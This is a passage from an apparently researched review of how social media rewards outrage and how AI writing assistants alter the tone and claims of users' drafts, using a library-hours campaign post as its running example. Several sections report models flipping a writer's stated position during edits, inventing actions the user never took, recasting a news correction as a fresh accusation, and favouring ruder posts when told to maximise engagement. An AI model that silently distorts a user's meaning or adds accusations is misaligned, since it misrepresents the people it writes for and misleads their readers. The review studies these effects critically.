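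Angry posts can also help the person they attack. *The paradox of viral outrage* (Reynolds, 2019) describes research in which mass condemnation of someone's offensive remark increased sympathy for the offender. That research was about individuals, so a council may not attract the same sympathy, but a councillor named in a post might.

### How likes teach people to post angrily

The resident will see likes within minutes but will probably never learn that a councillor read the post and decided not to reply. This gives people a reason to repeat whatever gets likes. Brady and colleagues tested whether they do, using 12.7 million tweets and two experiments.

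In the Twitter data, people posted slightly more outrage after their earlier outrage had received more likes and shares. About half of the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court hearings. The others, who were generally less political, had tweeted about a passenger whom United Airlines removed by force from an overbooked plane. The researchers controlled for how often each person tweeted, how much outrage they had posted in the past week and how much feedback their other tweets had received. The effect was smaller for people with a longer history on Twitter, who may already have learned what their followers like. Feedback on merely negative tweets had a weaker effect in the Kavanaugh group and no clear effect in the United group.

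Users also seemed to copy the people in their networks. Those with more ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage, even after the researchers controlled for users' own politics, and feedback changed their behaviour less. The researchers could not tell from these data whether such networks made people angrier or angry people chose them.

The experiments dealt with that problem by assigning people to a network. In the first, 120 participants scrolled through 12 tweets from a simulated network. Half saw a feed in which nine tweets expressed outrage, and the rest saw only neutral tweets. Participants then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, trying to get as many likes as possible. Those who saw the outraged feed were about five times as likely to start with an outraged tweet as with a neutral one, while those who saw the neutral feed usually started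 with a neutral tweet. Outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and both groups chose them more often as the task went on.

In the second experiment, also with 120 people, participants in the neutral network got more likes for neutral tweets and learned to choose them. People can evidently learn restraint as well as outrage if restraint gets likes. The task was artificial, because the researchers supplied the tweets and gave participants an incentive to collect likes. But a user also chooses between two ready-made versions when an assistant offers a calm draft and an angry one.

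### Facebook's points for reactions

A platform can change these rewards for everyone at once. In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would promote interaction between friends and family, partly for users' well-being. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) used internal documents to show that the company was also worried about falling numbers of comments, likes and reshares. Facebook's new measure of success gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment. These points were then multiplied according to how the people involved knew each other.

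Without those multipliers, the calm library post would score 100 points if it got 40 likes and two long comments. The angry version would score 370 with 20 likes, ten angry faces and ten long comments, even if half the comments accused the resident of being unfair. Similarly, a post by the publisher BuzzFeed about things "almost all white people" are guilty of saying drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people who criticised BuzzFeed for writing it or argued with each other about race.

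In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team had gone from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. The team put this down to the new algorithm. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "ultimately 'you use what works'". Parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints.

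These are the parties' own accounts, and they have an obvious motive to blame Facebook for their own nastiness. The Polish figure is one unnamed team's estimate. Still, Facebook's data scientists also concluded that weighting reshares so heavily had made angry voices louder. A company spokesman replied that partisan divisions were growing long before Facebook existed, but that doesn't address the narrower claim that parties changed what they posted.

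Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, reported that from 2017 Facebook counted each "angry", "love", "haha", "wow" or "sad" reaction as five likes. People often mention only "angry" when they retell this story. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticised the article for its framing of the decision. "Angry" was also the least used reaction, with 429 million clicks a week against 11 billion for "love". Comments and reshares, which earned up to 30 points each, probably rewarded outrage more than the "angry" reaction did.

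Facebook cut the weight of each reaction to that of four likes in 2018 and one and a half likes in 2020. In September 2020 it stopped counting "angry" altogether. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were as active as before. If a campaigner had worked out in 2019 what did well on Facebook, those findings would have been out of date by then, and Facebook did not publish the weights that would have shown the change.

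## What assistants do to the tone of ordinary drafts

In most of the available studies, assistants tend to make a draft calmer and friendlier when nobody asks for anger, though they often make its opinion sound stronger. This is some evidence that they haven't learned to add outrage, which was a reasonable concern because people who earn likes for outrage tend to post more of it, and an assistant trained on similar rewards might do the same. But none of these studies counted the accusations that assistants added, and most reported averages, which can hide the occasional draft that became much angrier.

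### How assisted drafts read to other people

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) came closest to a direct test in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. They asked 1,501 British adults about three political propositions each, from a pool of 100 on subjects such as healthcare, immigration and climate policy. For each proposition, the writer rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote a paragraph based on just one of these three. Writers could edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion. Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing which involved AI.

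The table shows how AI changed readers' impressions of the writer, in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Impression of the writer | Change with AI |
|---|---|
| Angry | −3.7 |
| Disgusted | −3.5 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Hopeful | +9.1 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Extreme in their political opinion | +4.5 |

Writers therefore seemed both less angry and more extreme, which is possible because a writer can express a strong opinion without outrage. The three models had similar effects, in that no model significantly raised readers' ratings on a measure where another significantly lowered them.

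The result for anger combines every kind of input, including cases where the model had only the writer's rating and so composed a text instead of editing one. Across the 20 impressions that readers rated on a 0 to 100 scale, AI moved the ratings by an average of 10.5 points when it had only the writer's rating, 6.0 points when it had to "improve" a full paragraph, and 4.8 points when it had to "rewrite" one. The fall in anger is probably also smaller when an assistant edits a finished draft.

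Average anger can fall even if some drafts become much angrier. If AI made 98 of every 100 paragraphs seem 4.2 points less angry and the other two seem 20 points angrier, the average would still fall by 3.7 points.

The effect also depended on the original paragraph, because AI pulled paragraphs towards a common style and so changed unusual ones the most. It made writers who had seemed unconfident seem about 18 points more confident, but added fewer than 3 points for those who had already seemed very confident. Röttger and colleagues found the same kind of pattern on all 20 scales. So the angriest paragraphs lost the most anger, calm ones lost less, and some of the calmest may have gained a little. The library post is calm, so the average is a poor guide to how AI would change it.

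Few writers corrected the AI's version, though most disliked the idea of AI making their political views seem more extreme. They edited it only 23% of the time, usually lightly, and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, warnings about such effects did not change how often people edited or which version they preferred. A resident who receives an altered library post may well publish it without editing it.

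### Angry posts about climate change

In *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined how models respond to text that is already emotional. They gave four models 12,200 tweets and 10,900 Reddit comments about climate change. In one task, the model was told to continue the text as if it were the author. In the other, it received the text with no instruction and replied. A classifier then labeled the originals and the models' texts as anger, disgust, fear, sadness, joy, surprise or neutral.

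The researchers mainly conclude that the models moved emotional text towards neutral and expressed emotions less intensely than people did. When Google's Gemma continued angry Reddit comments, 34% of the continuations were also angry. When it replied to angry comments, more than half of the replies were neutral. But Gemma sometimes introduced anger, replying angrily to 21% of the comments that expressed disgust and 14% of those that expressed surprise.

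The paper is less clear about whether the models increased or reduced anger overall. It mainly concludes that they toned emotions down, but Xu and colleagues also write that the overall proportion of anger increased in all cases. Both could be true. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 comments are angry and 34 of them stay angry. If one in ten of the other 900 becomes angry, the total rises to 124, even though most of the originally angry comments no longer are.

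The paper's comparison of emotional intensity doesn't resolve this. Its table lists the same seven rows of results for Twitter and Reddit but matches them to different emotions, so the results for at least one platform are probably wrong. The general drift towards neutral text has better support than any claim about the total amount of anger.

These results also have limited relevance to drafting assistants in late 2026. The models were Gemma 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all from 2024, and neither task involved editing. Continuing a post is fairly close to a request such as "finish this for me", but in a reply the model writes in its own voice, and a model that answers an angry person calmly might still make that person's draft harsher on request.

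### A political forum after ChatGPT's release

Laboratory tasks can't show what happens when people use assistants as they please. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, studied almost 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They compared the three months before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with the three months after it. Because political talk changes with the seasons, they subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier:

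effect = (after − before, in 2022–23) − (after − before, in 2021–22)

This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes any change that happens every winter. It doesn't remove events that happened only in the second winter.

After the release, liberal-leaning users' comments moved further left and conservative-leaning users' comments moved further right, judging by how closely their phrases matched those of Democrats and Republicans in Congress. Toxicity and hostility also fell slightly. The average toxicity score fell by about 0.002 in both groups, which was statistically significant only at the 10% level. Wang and colleagues equate this to moving a typical comment from the middle of the toxicity ranking to the least toxic fifth. The change in rank is large because half of all comments scored 0.003 or less, so a tiny reduction moves a comment past many others. The fall was about 1%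 of the mean score of 0.173. The fall in hostility was clearer statistically, but was less than 1% of the mean.

Anger barely changed. The researchers divided users into four groups by political leaning and how often they commented, and the change was statistically significant in only one. 
Frequent conservative-leaning commenters' anger scores fell by 0.0015, compared with an average score of 0.152 for all comments. Wang and colleagues concluded that AI use had no notable link to emotional content.

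The study had no data on who had used ChatGPT, so it inferred use from longer comments, more passive verbs, more predictable wording and the scores of a detector that OpenAI had released in 2019. Part of the analysis treated the 30% of comments that the detector rated least human as AI-assisted. This label is very rough. The detector gave the median comment only a 16.5% probability of being human, even though three of the four periods in the data came before ChatGPT existed, so many of the "AI-assisted" comments must have been people's own work.

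The before-and-after comparison doesn't depend on that detector, but the cause of the improvement in civility is uncertain. Civility improved most among frequent commenters, whose writing showed fewer signs of AI use, and it also improved in comments that the researchers classed as human. They suggest that polite AI-assisted comments may have changed the forum's norms. Alternatively, people may have calmed down after the midterm elections of 8 November 2022, which had no counterpart in 2021. The researchers tested for such events by pretending that ChatGPT had come out on earlier dates, but the tests they describe concerned political slant, not hostility.

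The Reddit data therefore show little about how an assistant changes a particular draft, but they make it unlikely that ChatGPT caused a surge of anger on this forum in its first three months.

### Opinions that change during a polish

Tsirtsis and colleagues came closer to ordinary drafting by having models edit tweets that people had written about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Along with the system prompt about preserving voice and meaning, they gave the models one of three user requests: to improve the post, to make it more engaging, or to write a more polished version. They scored each text from 0, against the topic, to 1, in favour of it.

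The edits usually moved a post's score without changing which side the post took, but sometimes they switched its side. The table shows how often this happened to posts about two of the topics.

| Model and topic | From against to in favour | From in favour to against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, feminism | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, acknowledging climate change | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B, feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% |
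| Gemma 3 12B, acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% |

Some of these reversals will be scoring errors, since the classifiers were right about only 82% of the human posts on feminism. But the errors would have to be very lopsided to produce such figures on their own.

These scores measure which side a post takes, so they can't show whether it became angrier. The paper and its appendix also combine the results for the three requests, treating the wording as random variation, so they can't show whether asking for "more engaging" changed the posts more than asking for "more polished" did.

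The paper includes a dozen pairs of original and edited posts, which give some idea of tone. None of the edits adds an accusation, and several remove one. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote a tweet with the hashtag #AbortionIsMurder as a message about "respect & dignity" that ended with #ProChoice. Another tweet asked whether the country was "so desperate" that it would consider a woman over 60 for president, and Qwen3 32B turned it into praise for experience. In a third, Ministral 3 8B replaced a named opponent, "Liberals", with "Critics".

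These pairs show that removing outrage can change what a post says. The abortion tweet's whole point was its accusation, so the model could not make it pleasant without abandoning the writer's view. The researchers picked the pairs to illustrate changes of opinion, so the pairs don't show how common such edits are.

Röttger and colleagues also tried a 113-word instruction telling the model to keep the writer's position on the issue. It did not significantly reduce the model's tendency to make people seem more extreme. Using a reward model trained on readers' ratings to choose among several candidate texts did reduce the distortion, but writers were then less willing to accept the AI's text. A company that trains only on user approval would therefore have a reason to leave the distortion in.

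Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button* that LinkedIn was replacing its rewriting button with a feature that proofreads posts without changing the user's voice. In the library example, this is like replacing request B, "Make this more engaging", with request A, "Proofread this", which gives the assistant less reason to change a post's tone. Testers could check whether the new tool preserves the user's voice by comparing posts before and after proofreading.

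### Assistants that soften

Assistants seem to soften drafts somewhat by default. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) describes a game in which people and language models wrote emails. People's emails varied widely in tone, and some were curt, dismissive or annoyed. When a language model rewrote them, they became more formal and more empathetic, like the emails that models wrote themselves. The researchers think the change of tone probably helped some emails get a better decision. That could help the resident, who wants something from the councillors.

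In *From Notepad AI to Social Media*, Hasan, Soumik and Shahid (2026) propose a system that would find harmful comments, rewrite them and show readers only the gentler version. To test the rewriting, they gave Microsoft's Phi-3 model 15,383 posts from a hate-speech collection and 15,294 from a collection of toxic comments. The model rewrote each one in four styles taken from the writing tool in Windows Notepad: formal, casual, inspirational and humorous. A classifier assigned one of six emotions to each text before and after rewriting.

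The emotion changed in 57 to 76% of cases, depending on the style and the collection. In one collection, the classifier labelled 6,529 of the original texts angry. With the most effective style, it labelled only 207 of them angry and 5,146 happy. The least effective style left 2,588 angry.

That least effective style also produced some anger. Of the 6,166 texts the classifier had originally labeled happy, it labeled 904 (about 15%) angry after the rewrite. The "happy" texts may have included a good deal of mockery that plainer wording exposed, because they came from collections of abusive material and the classifier had no neutral category. Still, a rewrite meant to calm people down can make anger more visible.

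Hasan and colleagues also maintain that the rewrites keep the meaning of the original, but their measure covers only emotion. It is hard to see how thousands of angry texts could become happy without losing some of what their writers meant. For a threat or an insult, that loss may be welcome. For a complaint about a broken promise, the reader may no longer learn that anyone did anything wrong. (Whether unrequested softening can also manipulate readers is a separate question.)

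An assistant can instead offer several versions and let the user choose. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (Møller, Romero and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that included such a tool. In groups of five, 680 Americans discussed cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. The tool suggested replies that agreed with another person's comment, disagreed with it or stayed neutral. People chose agreement 49% of the time and disagreement 21% of the time, and they preferred agreement slightly more strongly when discussing basic income than when discussing pets.

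The researchers did not report how angry these replies were, and people can disagree without outrage. Still, the result suggests that people don't automatically choose the most combative option an assistant offers. But these were short conversations in small groups, and a campaigner with followers to please might choose differently, especially after seeing an angry post do well. Agreeable suggestions also didn't guarantee a pleasant discussion. Groups with any of the four AI tools that Møller and colleagues tested gave more "dislike" reactions than groups without AI.

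### What to expect from "Proofread this"

For request A, the main evidence against the general pattern of assistants making text calmer comes from Abdulhai and colleagues, who had three models edit 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The instructions ranged from fixing the grammar to improving or expanding the essay. The models roughly doubled the use of both positive and negative emotional language, and the increase in negative language might look like the first sign of outrage.

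The doubling of emotional words is weaker evidence than it sounds. An essay about self-driving cars probably contains few such words to begin with, so doubling them may add only a handful. Negative words can also be used without blaming anyone. Asked for a general revision, GPT-5 mini changed one student's "death of an Arizona woman at the hands of a self-driving Uber" to "the fatal Arizona collision involving an autonomous Uber". "Fatal" is a negative word, but the student's version came closer to naming a culprit. A word count could therefore show more negativity in an edit that assigned less blame.

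This may be why the results for the essays seem to conflict with those for the political paragraphs, which readers found less angry after AI had worked on them. Abdulhai and colleagues measured the language of the text, while Röttger and colleagues asked readers what they thought the writer felt. Readers' impressions are the more relevant measure for outrage framing, although it would be best to ask readers directly whether the text accuses anyone.

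The resident who asks an assistant to proofread the calm library post will therefore probably get a calm post back. The better-documented danger is that the assistant changes the claims. It might turn "plans to cut" into "will cut", which is wrong if the council hasn't decided, and a resident who checks only for angry words would miss that edit.

A resident with an angry draft has more reason to worry that an assistant will remove the anger. If the draft makes the justified complaint "They broke their promise, and they owe us an explanation," an assistant that follows the general tendency might return "We are disappointed by the change to Saturday hours and would welcome more information." The revision omits both the broken promise and the people who broke it.

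None of this rules out that assistants occasionally add outrage in response to request A. To fill that research gap, testers would have to give current assistants many calm drafts, ask only for a proofread, and count how many come back with an accusation. Even if they checked 300 drafts and found no added outrage, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. At that rate, a service that proofreads a million posts a day would add outrage to 10,000 of them.

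## What changes when the goal is engagement

An assistant has more reason to change the tone of a calm post when asked to "Make this more engaging" (request B) or "Get this shared as widely as possible" (request C) than when asked to proofread it. In one 2026 study, language models told to find engaging posts picked ruder and gloomier ones. In another 2026 study, software that predicts likes and shares chose rewrites that added a speaker, a grievance or an opponent. Neither study had an assistant edit someone's draft with engagement as the only instruction, so they are better evidence of what models treat as engaging than of what they would write.

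### Picking ten posts out of a hundred

*Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) studied AI models as curators of social media posts, a job platforms have started giving them. The researchers collected 5,000 posts from each of X, Bluesky and Reddit. In each trial, they drew 100 posts at random from one platform and told a model to pick ten. They tested GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, though newer models have since surpassed all three.

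Only the opening instruction varied. The "engaging" version asked for posts that would get the most likes, shares and comments. The "popular" version asked for posts that would be most "popular/viral with a general audience". Others asked for posts that were informative, likely to start a debate, or interesting to a general audience, and a neutral version just said "Rank these posts." The researchers ran 100 trials for each of the 54 combinations of model, platform and instruction. The models therefore read 540,000 posts, counting repeats, and picked 54,000. (The paper describes the larger figure as the number of selections.)

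The researchers then compared the picks with the pools they came from. They measured toxicity with a classifier called Detoxify, and sentiment with another tool whose scale runs from −1 to +1. The table shows how much the average pick differed from the average post in the pool.

| Model | Toxicity, "engaging" | Toxicity, "informative" | Sentiment, "engaging" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.138 | −0.103 | −0.153 |
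| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.120 | −0.101 | −0.134 |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.028 | −0.055 | −0.027 |

The pools had an average toxicity of about 0.13 across the three platforms. Claude's picks therefore averaged about 0.27 when the goal was engagement and about 0.03 when it was information. Most posts score near 0 and a few score near 1, so the engagement goal's rise of 0.138 above the pool average could mean one or two extra very rude posts in every ten. GPT-4o mini's picks shifted in the same directions but much less, which suggests that the effect varies between models and that developers may be able to reduce it.

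The paper's title refers to a different result. The models picked posts with higher polarisation scores under almost every instruction, and the neutral instruction raised the score more (by 0.208) than the engaging one did (by 0.157). This may have more to do with the posts' subjects than with hostility. The average polarisation score was 0.45 on X, 0.80 on Bluesky and 0.82 on Reddit, and the share of posts about news and social concerns was 45%, 78% and 82% respectively. The score follows the share of news so closely that it is weak evidence about outrage.

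The larger share of news posts doesn't explain the rise in toxicity in the same way. On X, the neutral instruction increased the share of news posts by 35 percentage points and the engaging instruction by 28, but the neutral one produced no comparable rise in toxicity. Something about the word "engagement", or the list of likes, shares and comments after it, led the models to ruder posts.

### "Popular" and "engaging"

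The models responded differently to "popular" and "engaging", though a campaigner might use the two words interchangeably. "Engaging" produced the most negative picks of all six instructions. Under "popular", toxicity rose less than under "engaging", and the picks were more cheerful and less polarised.

The two instructions differed in more than one word, so the study can't isolate the cause. The word "comments" may have led to more quarrelsome picks, since people often comment to object. Or the phrase "a general audience" may have discouraged posts that would please one camp and annoy everyone else. The results fit this second explanation quite well, since the three instructions that mentioned a general audience tended to produce more cheerful picks than the other three.

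The models seem to have learned an association between rudeness and engagement. They saw only the text of each post, without like counts or author names, and chose from the same kinds of pools under every instruction, so the association must have come from training. Pagan and colleagues suggest that Claude and Gemini in particular have learned to connect mildly toxic language with engagement. That is plausible, because the internet is full of posts with their reaction counts attached and articles about how anger gets clicks. The researchers didn't trace the association to particular training data or check whether the posts the models picked had received more reactions.

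### Why picking is not drafting

A model that picks rude posts won't necessarily write them. In these trials, the model had to return ten posts and could not improve them. If the liveliest posts in the pool were also the rudest, it could not pick the liveliest without picking the rudest. But a drafting assistant can write a better first line and leave out the insults.

Developers also train models to write civilly, but that training may have little effect on how the models rank other people's writing. Pagan and colleagues similarly note that a model can moderate the opinions it expresses while still recommending divisive posts. The researchers cut posts off at 200 characters to save space, so the models sometimes received an angry opening without the explanation that followed it.

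Models can also become less civil when they imitate a particular person's writing. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) describes tests in which models wrote replies as specific social media users. The models generally stayed polite when they had little information about the user. After reading samples of the user's comments, they produced toxic replies, and nearly all of them tended to exceed the level of toxicity in the samples. Gemini models often exceeded human levels. The tests involved role-play rather than editing, but some people give an assistant their old posts and ask it to match their voice. An assistant imitating the library campaigner's two angriest posts from last year could write something angrier than either.

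The picking experiment applies most directly to advice. Suppose the resident has written three versions of the library post and asks, "Which of these will get the most engagement?" The assistant's task is then almost the same as the models' task in the trials. If it recommends the version that calls the councillors thieves, it has suggested outrage framing, even though the resident wrote the post.

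### What people like and what they share

Whether such advice would be correct depends on what people on a given platform respond to. In *The Politics Attention Makes*, Törnberg (2026) trained reward models to predict engagement from a post's text alone, using about 813,000 posts from X, 500,000 from Bluesky and 950,000 from Mastodon, a network of independently run servers where most feeds are chronological. The posts covered every subject, not just politics.

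A celebrity's dull post can get more likes than a brilliant one by somebody with 50 followers. Törnberg therefore began by estimating how much engagement each post should get, given the author's number of followers and the hour, weekday and month of posting. The reward models learned to predict only the remainder:

adjusted engagement = log(actual engagement) − log(engagement expected from followers and timing)

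Suppose an account of a certain size usually gets 10 shares on a Tuesday evening, and one of its posts gets 20. On a logarithmic scale, that post scores about the same as a celebrity's post that gets 2,000 shares instead of the usual 1,000, because both did twice as well as expected. The adjustment can't account for any differences in the kinds of followers that equally large accounts have, or for cases where the platform showed one post to far more people.

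Törnberg then measured which features of the text were associated with high predictions. Posts that told a personal story, expressed affinity with others, or showed respect, compassion or positive emotion had higher predicted likes on all three platforms.

Sharing differed much more across platforms. For X, Törnberg retrained the model without posts that contained links, since people may share a news story for its source rather than the post's wording. The table gives partial correlations between features of a post and its predicted shares, controlling for factors such as length, followers and timing.

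| Feature of the post | Shares on X | Shares on Mastodon |
|---|---|---|
| Personal story | −0.216 | −0.046 |
| Affinity with others | −0.167 | +0.078 |
| Nuance | −0.145 | +0.137 |
| Reasoning | −0.087 | +0.175 |
| Insults, attacks on identity | +0.107 to +0.123 | +0.041 and +0.064 |

On X, posts with a personal story tended to get more likes and fewer shares, while posts with insults tended to get more shares. One explanation is that a like is a friendly gesture towards the author, while a share puts the post in front of the sharer's own followers, who may care more about a quarrel than about a stranger's personal story. On Mastodon, posts that gave reasons did best, although insults had a small positive correlation there too. On Bluesky, neutral and unemotional posts had the highest predicted shares.

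On X, posts with insults had slightly higher predicted sharing. The correlation was 0.12, which accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation in the model's predictions, and those predictions were themselves only loosely related to actual sharing, with a correlation of 0.24. Nuanced posts had more predicted views, and insults made almost no difference to predicted views. Even the data on X therefore don't support using insults to get a post seen by more people, as opposed to shared.

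People scrolling through X may think that successful posts are angry partly because of the replies. *Where Does Rhetorical Distortion Live?* (Yu, Chen and Wang, 2026) measured exaggerated and loaded wording in posts by 330 influencer accounts on six platforms. X had by far the highest scores when the study counted each post together with its top five replies. Scored separately, the replies had 3.5 times as much of this wording as the posts, or 1.5 times as much at equal length. The creators' own posts on X were no worse than those on YouTube or Bluesky. If insults brought large rewards on X, these professionals would presumably have learned to use more of them. However, the sample was small, with 53 accounts on X, and the researchers chose the accounts by hand.

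### How rude is too rude?

A little hostility may help a post while a lot hurts it, a pattern that an average correlation can hide. To test for this, Törnberg sorted posts by their Perspective toxicity score and compared the predictions at each level. On X, the predictions for likes, and for likes and shares combined, rose until toxicity reached about 0.14, about twice the median score of 0.065, and then fell. On Bluesky, the peak was at about 0.31. On Mastodon, the most toxic posts had higher predictions, but there were very few of them.

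The 1% of X posts with the highest predictions for likes and shares combined had a median toxicity score of 0.039, below the median for all posts. So although a slightly hostile post may do better on average than a bland one, most posts that do extremely well succeed for other reasons.

This makes the picks by Claude and Gemini look like an exaggeration of what works. The association they had learned has some basis in sharing on X, but they applied it to three platforms and to likes as well as shares. Their picks may have been better justified for comments, which the "engaging" instruction mentioned and Törnberg's main reward models left out.

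The evidence on moral language also calls for caution. Törnberg found that moral word lists were not a dominant predictor of engagement, or even a consistently positive one. The pooled studies found roughly 12% more sharing per moral-emotional word, but they mostly covered political disputes, while Törnberg's posts covered all topics. Törnberg's lists also measured moral content in general, and purely moral words made almost no difference to the sharing of political tweets in the 2017 study.

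The method of measurement may also matter. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse*, used a language model to label the kinds of argument in 226,775 videos about climate change. Videos with moral appeals got the most likes per view. Emotional appeals also did well, while appeals to logic and to experts did worse. Word lists may miss moral and emotional appeals, as they seem to have done in the earlier tweet collections. But people who choose to watch a climate video are also a more sympathetic audience for these appeals than the general public on X.

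### Nine sentences rewritten for reactions

So far, the reward models had only scored posts that people had written for their own reasons. Törnberg also used them to choose between rewrites, which is closer to what an assistant would do with request B or C.

The test began with nine neutral statements in everyday, news or institutional language. GPT-5 mini rewrote each one in eight styles: sensational, angry, conflictual, populist, moralised, personal, positive and informational. Each platform's reward model then scored the candidates by predicted likes and shares combined, and the highest-scoring candidate was selected.

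Törnberg ran this contest under two limits on how much a rewrite could change the meaning. Each limit set minimum scores on two automatic tests. The first test represents each text's meaning as a list of numbers and measures how similar the lists are, with a maximum of 1. The second divides the number of content words the two texts share by the total number of distinct content words in both. The strict limit required at least 0.78 on the first test and 0.45 on the second, and the loose limit required at least 0.65 and 0.30. The table shows how much the winning rewrites raised the predicted score.

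| Platform | Strict limit | Loose limit |
|---|---|---|
| X | +0.087 | +0.396 |
| Bluesky | +0.095 | +0.457 |
| Mastodon | +0.098 | +0.591 |

The scores are on a logarithmic scale. If the logarithms are natural, the gains on X mean roughly 9% more predicted engagement under the strict limit and 49% more under the loose one. Most of the available gain therefore came from changing the sentence's meaning.

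One of the nine statements, "Participants may submit written comments during the consultation period", could have come from the library campaign. Under the loose limit, the speaker in the winning version for X announces that they are officially submitting a comment and adds that "they can't ignore us if enough voices show up". This version sets "us" against "they". It implies that the officials would like to ignore the public, which the original gives no evidence for, and it reports an action that the user may not have taken. It is also a fairly effective call to respond, and much milder than "Shameful".

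The winning rewrite for Mastodon was angrier. The original said that parliament would review a housing plan next month, and the rewrite called it "infuriating that our homes and futures are being bargained over". An angry rewrite could win even though reasoned posts had the highest predicted shares on Mastodon, because the contest also counted likes, and emotional intensity was associated with more likes there.

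GPT-5 mini wrote the angry, conflictual and moralised versions because Törnberg asked for them. The reward model then chose from a set in which at least half the versions were of this kind. The experiment therefore shows what gets selected when predicted engagement decides, not whether GPT-5 mini produces outrage unasked. Nine statements are also too few for a reliable estimate, and no readers saw the rewrites. The gains are only predictions, from models that explained less than a tenth of the variation in engagement on X and Bluesky, and about a third on Mastodon.

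The probe is still informative about a product a company could easily build. A platform has the reaction data to train such a reward model, and it can generate eight versions of a post and show the user only the highest-scoring one. If one of the eight is angry, the user may receive it even though no one chose anger for that post. A company could also train the writing model itself on such scores, as researchers have done with simulated audiences.

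A limit on meaning would help less than its name suggests. "The council plans to cut the library's Saturday hours" and "The council is stealing the library's Saturday hours" use seven different content words between them and share four (council, library, Saturday and hours). That gives a score of 0.57, which easily passes the strict version of the word test. The other test might catch the change, but both tests measure similarity, and an accusation can be very similar to the fact it distorts. Törnberg did not check the rewrites for accuracy and warns against reading them as proof that platforms cause misinformation.

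### Asking for a more engaging article

The best available evidence of an unprompted change of tone under something like request B comes from journalism. In *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025) gave GPT-4o mini 13,508 articles from *The New York Times* and asked it to make each one more engaging and able to "attract more attention", without mentioning anger, conflict or politics. The same model then rated the articles from 1 to 10, so "engagement" in this study means the model's rating of how interesting an article is, not how readers reacted.

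The average engagement rating rose from 7.68 to 8.99, and the average political polarisation rating rose from 5.53 to 5.89. The second increase is small, and the scoring may have exaggerated it. The model rated each original on its own but rated the engaging version next to a deliberately dull one, which could have made the engaging version look more provocative.

In one of the published examples, GPT-4o mini rewrote the newspaper's May 2020 report that health officials in Washington State had withdrawn a claim about "Covid-19 parties", at which people supposedly tried to catch the virus. The newspaper said in its headline that the parties probably hadn't involved intentional spread. GPT-4o mini changed the headline to "The Shocking Rise of 'Covid-19 Parties'" and called the gatherings "reckless events". It kept the officials' retraction, but put it after several sentences of alarm.

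This is close to outrage framing, though nobody asked for it. The new version has culprits, a verdict on their behaviour and words meant to alarm, all placed where most readers will stop reading. It also turns a correction into a new accusation. The researchers chose the example to illustrate their point, so it shows that a model can do this, but not how often. The phrase "attract more attention" is also a stronger hint than anything in request B.

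The same study suggests that the accusation was unnecessary. The researchers had Gemini rate articles on 12 techniques and compared the ratings with the articles' engagement and polarisation scores. A strong opening and a clear narrative mattered most for engagement, while provocative language and a lack of balance mattered most for polarisation.

They also trained two versions of Meta's Llama 3 to rewrite articles, one to be engaging and the other to be engaging without becoming more polarising. By Gemini's ratings, the first raised engagement by 2.57 points and polarisation by 1.75. The second raised engagement by 2.13 points and polarisation by 0.80, so it kept about four-fifths of the engagement gain with less than half of the added polarisation. By Claude's ratings, the second version was the more engaging of the two, but the difference in polarisation was smaller.

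### The library post under B and C

If the aim of request B is likes, the edit is much the same whether the resident meant "pleasant to read" or "likely to collect reactions". Personal stories and warmth were associated with more likes on X, Bluesky and Mastodon, and a strong opening made articles more engaging. A first line about a child who learned to read at the Saturday story hour would suit either meaning. The assistant should ask whether the resident has such a story, not invent one. The winning rewrite for X did invent something similar, a speaker who was sending in a comment. The evidence on what people like doesn't justify answering B with "Shameful".

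Request C is harder because the edit that earns likes can reduce sharing. On X, posts do better on average when they drop the story and add an attack, though the expected benefit for a single post is tiny. On Mastodon they do better when they give reasons, and on Bluesky when they make a plain announcement. None of the data come from a town's Facebook group, where the resident will probably post. An assistant that suggests outrage for C before it knows where the post will appear is applying a weak finding about one platform to all of them. It would be better to ask where the post will appear, or to say that the suggestion is a guess.

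The company, rather than the user, may also set the goal. *RedOne 2.0* (2025) describes a tool that rewrites post titles on a social platform with more than 3 million users. The tool is designed to keep the original intent while optimising for engagement, and it increased the number of titles that invite comments and shares. The examples concern dehumidifiers, wedding photographs and travel cards in Japan, which are unlikely to provoke anger. But in part of the test, the platform used the new title directly instead of offering it to the creator. If the same tool were applied to a post about a council, it would be making silent edits under request C for someone who had made no request.

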